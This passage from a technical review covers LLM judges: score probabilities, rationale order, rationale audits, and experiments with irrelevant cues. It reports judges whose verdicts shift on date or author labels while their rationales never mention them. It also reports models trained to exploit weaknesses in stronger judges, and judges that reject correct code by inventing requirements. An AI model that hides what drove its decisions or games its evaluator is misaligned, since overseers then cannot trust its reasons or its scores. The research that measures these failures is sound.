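where q is the probability of each token. A judge with P(yes) at 0.55 and one with P(yes) at 0.98 would usually both write "yes", but the first is much closer to "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of this number, with many ties and most of the ranking information gone.

The same method works for numerical scores. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the written score is normally 7, but the weighted average is 7.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted average with the most likely score for four judges, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

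Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers on a nine-point scale, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The weighted averages reached 69% accuracy on those tied pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

More recent work mostly supports using the probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores based on probabilities usually beat written scores, although the best range for the scale varied with the judge and the dataset. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a pilot that trained models on four rewards derived from the same judgment. The logarithm of the judge's probability gave the largest gains in both mathematics and coding, and the binary verdict gave the smallest average gain, 7.3 points. Each reward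 had only one training run, so the ranking could change with more runs.

Writing a rationale first makes the probabilities a judge assigns to possible scores less informative. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation before the score, the probabilities became more concentrated on one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution on RewardBench fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When scores were averaged by probability, judging without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. When scoring answers separately, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one.

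Explanations helped small judges that had to choose a winner directly. On MT-Bench, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75% to 33% without an explanation. The same judge reached 82% without any explanation when it scored each answer separately and software compared the averages, so the need for a rationale depended on what the judge had to decide.

Researchers disagree about whether verdict probabilities are still useful once the judge has written a rationale. *SERPO* (2026) uses probabilities taken after the judge has reasoned as training rewards, so that a borderline case earns less than a clear one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) questions their usefulness because the verdict token only copies a decision the judge has already committed to in its rationale. A probability near 1 may then show that the rationale was clear, even if the decision was close.

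Some software skips the rationale and reads the verdict probabilities before the judge has written anything. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five small judges. In seven of ten conditions, accuracy changed by less than one point compared with letting the judge write and then reading its verdict. But the early reading was more sensitive to answer order on 924 pairs where the judge would have started with something other than a verdict in at least one order. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 90% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% when the verdict was read after the judge had written its answer. Almost all the flips in the early readings favoured whichever answer came first. The method can therefore make a judge look more biased than it is in normal use.

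Their remedy is to check whether the judge's most likely first token is a verdict and to let the judge write only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85% of the writing. The check still misses cases where the judge opens with one verdict and then argues for the other.

### One criterion per call or all together

Judging a reply against a dozen criteria one at a time takes a dozen calls. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the judge all the criteria in a single call and had it return an explanation and a verdict for each.

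Accuracy fell in seven of eight configurations, and so did agreement between repeated calls. The 3B judge's performance declined most. It marked more criteria as met, especially those early and in the middle of the list, and its explanations supported its verdicts much less often. Gpt-oss-20b changed far less.

Batching also made rewards more alike. With the 3B judge in science, the share of groups with eight identical rewards rose from 5% to 25% for one trained model and from 3% to 34% for the other. Even so, batching did not consistently make the trained models worse, since it gave the better score in six of 16 results. For a capable judge, the saving may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

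Asking several questions together can even help when the answer to one is useful for the next. Arunkumar V asked judges to rate explanations of denied requests, including whether acting on the explanation would work and how good it was overall. The chance that GPT-6 Luna, the strongest judge, gave a workable explanation a higher overall rating than an unworkable one was 94% when it had just answered the question about acting on the explanation, and 89% when each question had its own call. The earlier answer apparently worked like a rationale by directing the judge's attention to the problem that mattered.

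Batching is therefore more promising for related questions in a deliberate order than for a long list of separate criteria.

### Written feedback for revision

A judge's rationale can affect its verdict, and the judge's written feedback can also improve the reply being judged, as it did in all eight settings of Zhang and colleagues' revision experiment.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A model answered a question without seeing the grading criteria.
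2. The judge read the answer and the criteria, and chose from a list of improvement codes, such as one for checking facts and one for covering every part of the question.
3. In a separate call, the judge saw the answer and the codes but not the criteria, and wrote specific feedback.
4. The model revised its answer once, and gpt-oss-120b graded the result.

Keeping the criteria out of the third step made it harder for the judge simply to pass on the answer key.

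Scores alone can also improve a model's output. In a second experiment, the model wrote several replies and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The chosen reply beat a single reply by 7.8 points on average with four replies to choose from, and by 17.2 points with 40. But selection is limited to what the model has already written, so if all 40 replies to the person with chest pain leave out the number 119, the chosen reply will too. Feedback can point out that the number is missing.

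The judge wrote this feedback for the revision, not as the rationale for an earlier verdict, so it is still unclear whether ordinary grading rationales would help as much. To test this, the model could revise its answer once with the rationale and once with only the score.

### When a rationale helps the verdict

Tests on larger judges show that removing the rationale can do harm. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 13 judges compare answers to 650 questions. The judges explained themselves before giving a verdict in the main experiment and gave only the verdict in a second version. Each question had six answers, and the judges compared every pair in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two verdicts did not match.

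The easy set had answers from six models of very different strength. The hard set had six answers from the same model, so they were much closer in quality. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for five of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
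| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set and seven on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard items, while some of the strongest can do without it. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges on the hard set but improved without explanations, and Qwen3 4B, the smallest Qwen3 model tested, barely changed.

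The experiment also measured consistency rather than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, so it may have generated hidden reasoning even when prompted for only a verdict.

Having the judge write its criteria first helped more reliably. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, and inconsistency fell by 16%. Written criteria seem to help because the judge then applies the same standard from one comparison to the next.

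Models that can switch their reasoning traces on and off allow a more direct test. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench in both modes. They also gave the judges without traces a rubric written for each type of task. These are the accuracy figures for the 4-billion-parameter judge:

| Type of item | No reasoning trace | No trace, with rubric | Reasoning trace |
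|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning helped most where the judge had to check steps or notice subtle differences. It added little to ordinary chat, where the judge was already right on 95% of items. On safety, the rubric worked better than reasoning, probably because it stated the specific policy the judge had to apply. Even with a reasoning trace, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak a judge to reach 50% on either difficult chat or safety.

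*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar split with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning clearly helped with mathematics and coding, but gave small gains or losses on safety and knowledge questions. When it hurt, the judge had often brought in irrelevant considerations. To save computation, the paper proposes a router that turns reasoning on only for items likely to benefit.

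*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with reasoning judges can also produce stronger models than training with judges that don't reason, but only when the reasoning judges reasoned at length and had learned from the reasoning of a stronger judge. With enough training against a reasoning judge, however, a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned to write answers that exploited weaknesses in much stronger judges.

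Text before the verdict is therefore most useful when the judge has to work something out, such as whether a proof holds or a program runs correctly, and is capable enough to do it. The chest-pain criterion only requires noticing whether a number is present. For a small judge and a criterion this simple, the evidence slightly favours giving the verdict first, then an explanation for whoever reads the log. A judge's size does not reliably predict which order will work better, so a developer should try both on the same labelled items before choosing.

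## Audits of whether rationales support verdicts and match human reasons

In an audit, a person or a second model checks the judge's verdicts by reading each rationale and deciding which verdict it supports. If the judge returned a different verdict, its rationale contradicts its verdict.

Some auditors see the verdict and the rationale together and label the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. Others see only the rationale and infer the verdict from it. Hiding the verdict is the stricter test, because an auditor who knows it may read a vague rationale as support for it. Neither method requires the auditor to know the right answer, which makes audits easier to run, but a judge that makes the same mistake in its verdict and its rationale will pass.

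An audit can also compare the judge's reasons with the reasons human experts gave for the same item. This takes more work because someone has to collect the human reasons, but it can show when a judge reaches the right verdict for a poor reason.

### Errors by the auditor

The auditor can misread a rationale. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving the same rationales to people and to an automatic reader. Twelve judges had compared pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie and explaining each choice. The human readers, members of the research team, read 390 of these rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the question or the answers, and said which verdict each rationale supported.

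People did this well. Two readers agreed on 92% of the 135 rationales that both read. On a control set of 75 rationales written by human annotators, the readers correctly identified the annotator's choice 99% of the time.

The automatic reader was a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. It tested each rationale against three statements (A is better, B is better, the answers are equally good) and picked the one the rationale implied most strongly. It agreed with the human readers on only 72% of the judges' rationales, and in 30 of the 109 mismatches it swapped the two answers. Agreement was 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but 54% for Qwen3 32B's. With 24 to 39 rationales per judge, these figures are rough, but they suggest that an automatic audit can rank judges partly by how easy their prose is to read. The automatic reader also failed on human-written rationales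 in Yoruba. Thirteen said answer B was the best in every respect, and it read all 13 as favouring A.

Larger models can also be poor auditors. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had language models assess rationales for predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Their best agreement with a legal expert was mostly a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and this range is uncertain because it is based on only 30 documents.

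The question an auditor asks also affects the result. When Arunkumar V's judges rated only whether the stated reasons were correct, a workable explanation had a 56% to 62% chance of outscoring an unworkable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second judge asked whether the verdict itself is right can also make the same mistake as the first. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best judges disagreed with the human annotator, another also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons.

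### Correct programs that judges rejected

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) audited judges on more than 700 small Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired a correct program for each task with a version that had a known bug. The judge read the requirement and one program, without running it, and said whether the program met the requirement.

Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The shortest asked for a bare yes or no. Another asked for the verdict and then a brief explanation. The longest asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the error rates on HumanEval:

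| Judge | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only | Buggy programs accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
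| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the longest prompt, it accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 86% to 63%.

All three prompts put the verdict first, which tends to make rationales more consistent with it. Because the judge gave its verdict before writing a rationale, the request alone must have made it stricter. Asking for corrections may suggest that there is something to correct. Jin and Chen also note that the longer prompts may signal different review criteria.

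Across the 15 pairings of the five judges with the three collections, asking for an explanation alone raised false rejections in eight and lowered them in six. Asking for a fix as well raised them above the verdict-only level in all 15.

Small differences in these rates are weak evidence, however, because the rates vary from run to run. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again for a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 25% instead of 34%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed (71% instead of 73%), so run-to-run variation cannot explain its rise.

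Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the requirements are short descriptions in ordinary English and a program can fit one interpretation but not another. This could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs even when it gave only a verdict.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 rationales for rejecting correct programs by the fault they alleged. In 48%, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. The judge added a requirement that was not in the task in 14%, alleged a boundary error, such as `<` in place of `<=`, in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. These rationales are mistaken, but they do argue for rejection, so an audit that checks only whether rationales support verdicts would pass them.

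### Contradictions and their direction

To check consistency, Jin and Chen gave GPT-4o each verdict with its rationale and told it to say only whether the rationale supported the verdict, not whether the program was correct. The table shows how many rationales GPT-4o labelled contradictory or unclear for two of the judges. The programs came from HumanEval (328), MBPP (about 1,000) and QuixBugs (80).

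| Judge | Collection | Inconsistent, with explanation | Inconsistent, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 44 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 141 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 0 | 8 |

Asking for a fix also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's count on MBPP from 60 to 89. On QuixBugs, the count rose from 4 to 16 for Llama and from 2 to 18 for Mistral. Gemini improved on the two larger collections, so the effect depends on the judge.

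Outright contradictions were rare. The two prompts produced nearly 3,000 reviews per judge. The auditor found 61 contradictions from GPT-4o, 98 from Llama, 147 from Gemini and 158 from Mistral, or roughly 2% to 5% of each judge's reviews.

In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected code that the text approved. In most of the contradictions from Gemini (88%), Llama (73%) and Mistral (72%), the verdict accepted code that the text faulted. Claude's contradictions were more evenly split. If an action rule follows the verdict, GPT-4o's contradictions usually send code back to a programmer with an explanation that approves it, while Gemini's usually let code through with an explanation that describes a defect.

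GPT-4o audited its own rationales and those of the other judges. It may process text in its own style more easily or grade it more leniently, which could explain part of its low total.

Contradictions also reveal only a small share of a judge's errors. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4o rejected 96 correct HumanEval programs, but the auditor flagged only 11 of its rationales across the whole collection. Even if all 11 belonged to those false rejections, the other 85 rejections had rationales that supported them.

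Most of these judges are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1 by early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. Current models may reject fewer correct programs and contradict themselves less often, so operators should measure both rates on the judge they plan to use.

### Right verdicts with the wrong diagnosis

A judge can correctly reject a buggy program and still misdescribe the bug. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the rationales for correct rejections with each bug's known type and symptom. The rationales matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge and the collection, but matched the bug type in only 38% to 75%.

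Neither figure is easy to interpret. The symptom categories are broad, and one of them, "incorrect output", fits almost any rejection. The bug types overlap. In one example, a program that counts digits should loop until the number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The judge identified that condition in its rationale and said the loop should continue to 0. The audit counted this rationale as a mismatch because the judge described the bug as missing logic, while the reference label was a wrong value. A programmer could have fixed the bug from that rationale, so a low match rate does not always mean that the rationales would mislead.

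### What each action rule does with a contradiction

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and an auditor reads every rationale without error. The judge accepts or rejects each program, and its rationale is favourable or unfavourable. For the structured-evidence rule, the judge also returns an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input, and software runs the program to check. The numbers are invented.

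| Verdict and rationale | Correct programs | Buggy programs | Act on the verdict | Act on the rationale | Hold if they disagree | Act on structured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, favourable | 340 | 20 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Accept, unfavourable | 10 | 20 | Accept | Reject | Hold | Run the failing example |
| Reject, favourable | 15 | 5 | Reject | Accept | Hold | Accept, as there is no failing example |
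| Reject, unfavourable | 135 | 455 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Run the failing example |

Acting on the verdict leads to 190 mistakes, letting through 40 buggy programs and rejecting 150 correct ones. Acting on the rationale leads to 170 mistakes. Sending a person the 50 programs on which the verdict and rationale disagree leaves 155 mistakes among the other 950.

In this example, the held cases deserve the attention because the verdict is wrong in 70% of them, compared with 16% of the rest. A real judge may not show such a gap, and Jin and Chen do not report how often the contradicted verdicts were wrong. Still, when a verdict and its rationale contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

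The direction of the contradictions affects which cases to hold. An operator who fears bugs more than delays could hold only the accepted programs with unfavourable rationales. That would catch most of the contradictions from a judge like Gemini 2.0 Flash but very few from one like GPT-4o.

Most of the mistakes are in the bottom row, where the judge rejects 135 correct programs and gives reasons for rejecting them. Software can catch these mistakes by running the judge's failing example, since a correct program has no valid one, but reading the rationales does not help. The drawback is that the software would also release any buggy program for which the judge could not find a failing input.

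### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen tested a rule of this kind. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, software ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. The results determined the final verdict:

- If both versions passed and gave the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the program was accepted.
- If the original passed and the fix failed, the program was also accepted.
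- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, the judge could try again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settled nothing, the original verdict stood.

Averaged over the five judges, false rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose in 12 of 15 cases, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points.

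A team using the method on its own code would probably gain less. The collections come with tests that their correct programs should pass, and a team that has tests that good has little need for a judge's verdict. The method is more interesting where tests are incomplete, but it is also more likely to release a buggy program there, because two programs can agree on every available test and still behave differently on other inputs.

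### Coherent rationales for wrong verdicts

Tests can find bugs in code, but many judges compare answers on qualities such as relevance or naturalness, where the only reference is a person's preference. *PRIMEAPE* contains 2,205 pairs of answers. For each pair, a human annotator recorded a choice and written reasons on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. A judge's verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the annotator's choice.

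When the verdict was wrong, the human readers inferred that same verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they could not tell which verdict the rationale supported. When the verdict was correct, they inferred it no more often, from 85% of the rationales.

Consistency was therefore useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose 60% of a judge's verdicts are correct. If an operator keeps only those whose rationales support them, the share of correct verdicts becomes

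0.6 × 0.847 / (0.6 × 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.866) = 0.595

or 59.5%, about what it was before. The automatic reader gave a different impression on the same rationales. It found 79% consistency for correct verdicts and 70% for wrong ones, a gap that the human readers did not confirm.

The human results also suggest that an inconsistent rationale is weak evidence of a wrong verdict. Rationales did not clearly support the verdict for about 15% of correct verdicts and 13% of wrong ones. Roughly half of these rationales were unclear rather than contradictory, and some in Norwegian and Urdu were ungrammatical. A failed audit is therefore a reason to review the case, but not to reverse the verdict automatically.

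The consistency may be high because many rationales simply state the choice, as in "Response B is better because". Mikhailov and colleagues tested this by deleting every sentence that contained a word such as "better" or "equally" and running the automatic reader on what remained. It still recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 59% of the rationales and the annotator's choice from 22.5%. Allowing for the reader's errors, the arguments themselves seem to favour the wrong verdict.

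These arguments can be reasonable. In one comparison, both answers listed unique selling points for an online survey tool. The annotator preferred answer A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B, arguing that A listed general benefits of online software rather than features that set the product apart. Someone who saw only that rationale might side with the judge. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the label, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong probably reflect differences of opinion.

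Comparing the rationales with the annotators' own reasons was more informative than checking consistency. An automatic measure scored how much of the annotator's reasoning each rationale covered, on a scale from 0 to 100. Rationales for correct verdicts scored 36 to 39, and rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23. Mikhailov and colleagues did not check this measure against human readers.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

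Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a more exact comparison with human reasons. They used 1,000 pairs of answers on general, scientific, coding and multilingual questions, each with comments from human experts, and scored a judge in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on each pair into three to seven specific criticisms and drops vague or repeated ones.
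2. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, for example five, in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. A matching model rates how fully each of the judge's reasons expresses each human criticism, from 0 to 1.
4. The method pairs reasons with criticisms so that the total rating is as high as possible, using each reason and each criticism at most once.

The judge's score is the average, over all pairs of answers, of

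S / h

where S is the total rating of the matched reasons and h is the number of human criticisms. The one-to-one rule prevents a judge from earning credit for several criticisms with one broad reason, such as "A ignores the instructions". The paper calls this score rationale consistency, but it measures agreement with human reasons, not whether a rationale supports its verdict.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and the message that people should play in advance. The experts criticized answer A for leaving out the product's name, using hashtags and exceeding the limit, and answer B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred B, as the experts did. o3 made three of these four criticisms and scored 0.75. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without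 checking A's length, and scored 0.

The difference between the two models held across the full set, where their verdicts were about equally accurate but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The 19 models tested agreed with the human choice roughly 76% to 82% of the time, while their scores for reasons ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.36, GPT-4o 0.25 and o3-mini 0.21. The ranking was similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs with other annotators, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first there with 0.33. A developer who wants to show rationales to users or use them as feedback would learn little from verdict accuracy about which judge to choose.

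A top score of 0.4 may understate the judge's performance. The human lists contain only criticisms, so a judge gets no credit for justifying its choice by the winner's strengths. A judge limited to five reasons also cannot get a full score when the experts made seven criticisms. Two experts would not list exactly the same reasons, so without a score for a second expert, it is unclear how high a good judge should score.

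The choice of matching model matters less. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with the stronger DeepSeek R1 gave almost the same scores, though both models may match reasons differently from people. Even a perfect match would not prove that the reasons produced the verdict, since a rationale can omit what influenced the verdict.

### Training judges on human reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained judges in two ways. The usual method rewards only the verdict: 1 if it matches the human choice and 0 if not. Their alternative multiplies this by a reward for the reasons, which is higher when matched reasons come early in the list. Suppose the experts made four criticisms and the judge matches two of them, with its first and third reasons. The reward for the reasons is

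(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

where each fraction is the share of reasons up to that place that matched. If the fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. A wrong verdict reduces the total reward to 0 in either case.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human reasons, main set | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
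| Agreement with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. It rewarded careful checking no more than a shortcut that happened to reach the same verdict. More of the judge's reasons became generic claims, such as that one answer was more detailed.

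Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between answers. When the judges then supplied rewards for training a chatbot, the chatbot trained with the reason-rewarded judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for the other. On hard general prompts, its two-point gain was within the margin of error.

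Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. Their results show only that the reward favoured shortcuts, which a model can learn without any intent to deceive.

The form of the reward had a large effect on how often the judge's rationale contradicted its verdict. The rate was 7.8% when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, and 16.5% when they used a weighted sum of the rewards for the reasons (0.8) and the verdict (0.2). Under that sum, good reasons earn up to 0.8 even if the verdict is wrong, so the judge gains little from making the two agree. Multiplying the two rewards cut the rate to 0.9%.

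Yet the judge with the 16.5% contradiction rate was slightly more accurate, averaging 85.5% on the two benchmarks compared with 84.6% for the judge that almost never contradicted itself. Training can therefore remove contradictions without making verdicts more accurate. A contradiction in a single case is still a useful warning, because either the verdict or the rationale must be wrong, and a person can find out which before anyone acts on the verdict. Consistency is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct, so it doesn't justify skipping other checks.

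## Experiments with irrelevant cues and pressure

A rationale can support a verdict without mentioning what caused it. To test for this, researchers add a *cue*, a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as a note that one of two answers is newer. They keep everything else the same and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue.

### Labels for date, author and education

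In *The Silent Judge* (September 2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a one-sentence label to each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one and a 1950 date for the other, then swapped the labels and ran the judge again. The judge returned a JSON object with its choice and a brief reason.

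GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

The *verdict shift rate* is the difference between those two figures, here 72 − 42 = 30 percentage points. The paper describes it as the share of verdicts that flip, but flips in opposite directions cancel out. If ten verdicts moved toward the newer answer and ten toward the older one, the rate would be zero. The actual share of verdicts that flip is therefore at least as high as the rate. The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label, averaged over both ways of assigning the labels.

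A larger follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (February 2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and six kinds of label, again with 100 pairs per dataset and condition. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Texts | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
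| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Date | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human or AI author | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku is the clearest case of a hidden influence. The date labels changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts on stories, but none of the 200 rationales showed any sign that dates played a part.

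Qwen3 235B often mentioned the dates when it judged factual answers, but they still shifted its verdicts by 32 points, so acknowledging a cue does not remove its effect. The same model rarely mentioned dates when it judged stories, although they shifted its verdicts almost as much. A judge's openness about a cue can therefore vary with what it is judging.

Some of these labels are partly relevant. A factual answer from 1950 may be out of date, and a label attributing an answer to an expert is some evidence that the answer is accurate, so part of the shift on factual answers may be reasonable. The shift is harder to justify for stories, where it was larger on average (23 points, compared with 18) and acknowledgement was rarer (2%, compared with 10%).

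Small shifts, such as the −6 to +4 points from gender labels, are weak evidence of an effect, because ordinary variation between runs could produce them in a set of 100 pairs. All six judges are also old models, so the effects may differ in size in current ones.

### What a mention of the cue shows

The last row of the table shows that a judge can mention a cue in its rationales even when the cue has little effect on its verdicts. Qwen3 235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but the ethnicity label barely changed its verdicts. An auditor who searched for such references would flag a bias that does not appear in the verdicts.

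The acknowledgement rate is also calculated over all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. The 57% for Qwen3 235B therefore doesn't show how often the model mentioned the date when the date changed its verdict. A rate of zero doesn't have this problem, because the rate must then also be zero among the verdicts that the label changed.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (February 2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, and compared versions of the same application that differed in one attribute. They called an attribute an unverbalized bias if it moved decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Merely repeating the attribute did not count as citing it.

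In one case, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. The effects on hiring decisions were similarly small, mostly 3 to 5 points. Nobody could detect an effect of that size from a handful of decisions, but across 2,500 loan applications, 3.7 points amounts to a net increase of about 92 approvals.

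The measured rate of mentions also depends on how they are detected. In *Lie to Me*, Young (March 2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A keyword search, backed by a panel of models for unclear cases, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 82.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, judged that it did in 69.7%.

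The gap was widest for a hint that gave a professor's opinion, at 97% and 54%. A keyword search counts any reference to the professor, even if the model mentions the opinion and then argues for the answer on other grounds. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), shows that the choice of method can also change the models' ranking. Qwen3.5 27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Acknowledgement rates from studies that use different methods are therefore not comparable.

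*Lie to Me* also compared the models' reasoning traces with their final answers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. The percentages are rough, and these models were answering questions rather than judging, but the results suggest that a judge's trace may reveal a cue that its rationale leaves out. An operator who can log traces should therefore search both.

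### Whether silence makes a rationale unfaithful

A rationale can omit a cue and still be true. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judge for a brief explanation and told it to consider correctness and clarity. A judge that followed those instructions had little room to discuss dates, and everything it wrote may have been true.

Zaman and Srivastava (December 2025) make a general version of this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that any short account of a model's computation must leave things out, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete. To test this, they gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints and sampled many responses to each. If the models omit the hint only because a short account must leave things out, some responses should mention it.

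When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares beside an answer, extra samples did little to raise that chance. Selective reporting therefore explains some of the omissions, but not all. Operators usually have only one rationale, so they can miss hints that more samples would reveal.

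When a cue changes a judge's verdict, the two rationales defend opposite choices between the same two texts, and comparing them is one way to separate omission from invention. If the judge calls answer A clearer in one rationale and answer B clearer in the other, at least one rationale is wrong. But if it cites A's clarity in one and B's detail in the other, both may be true, and the cue may only have changed which quality counted for more.

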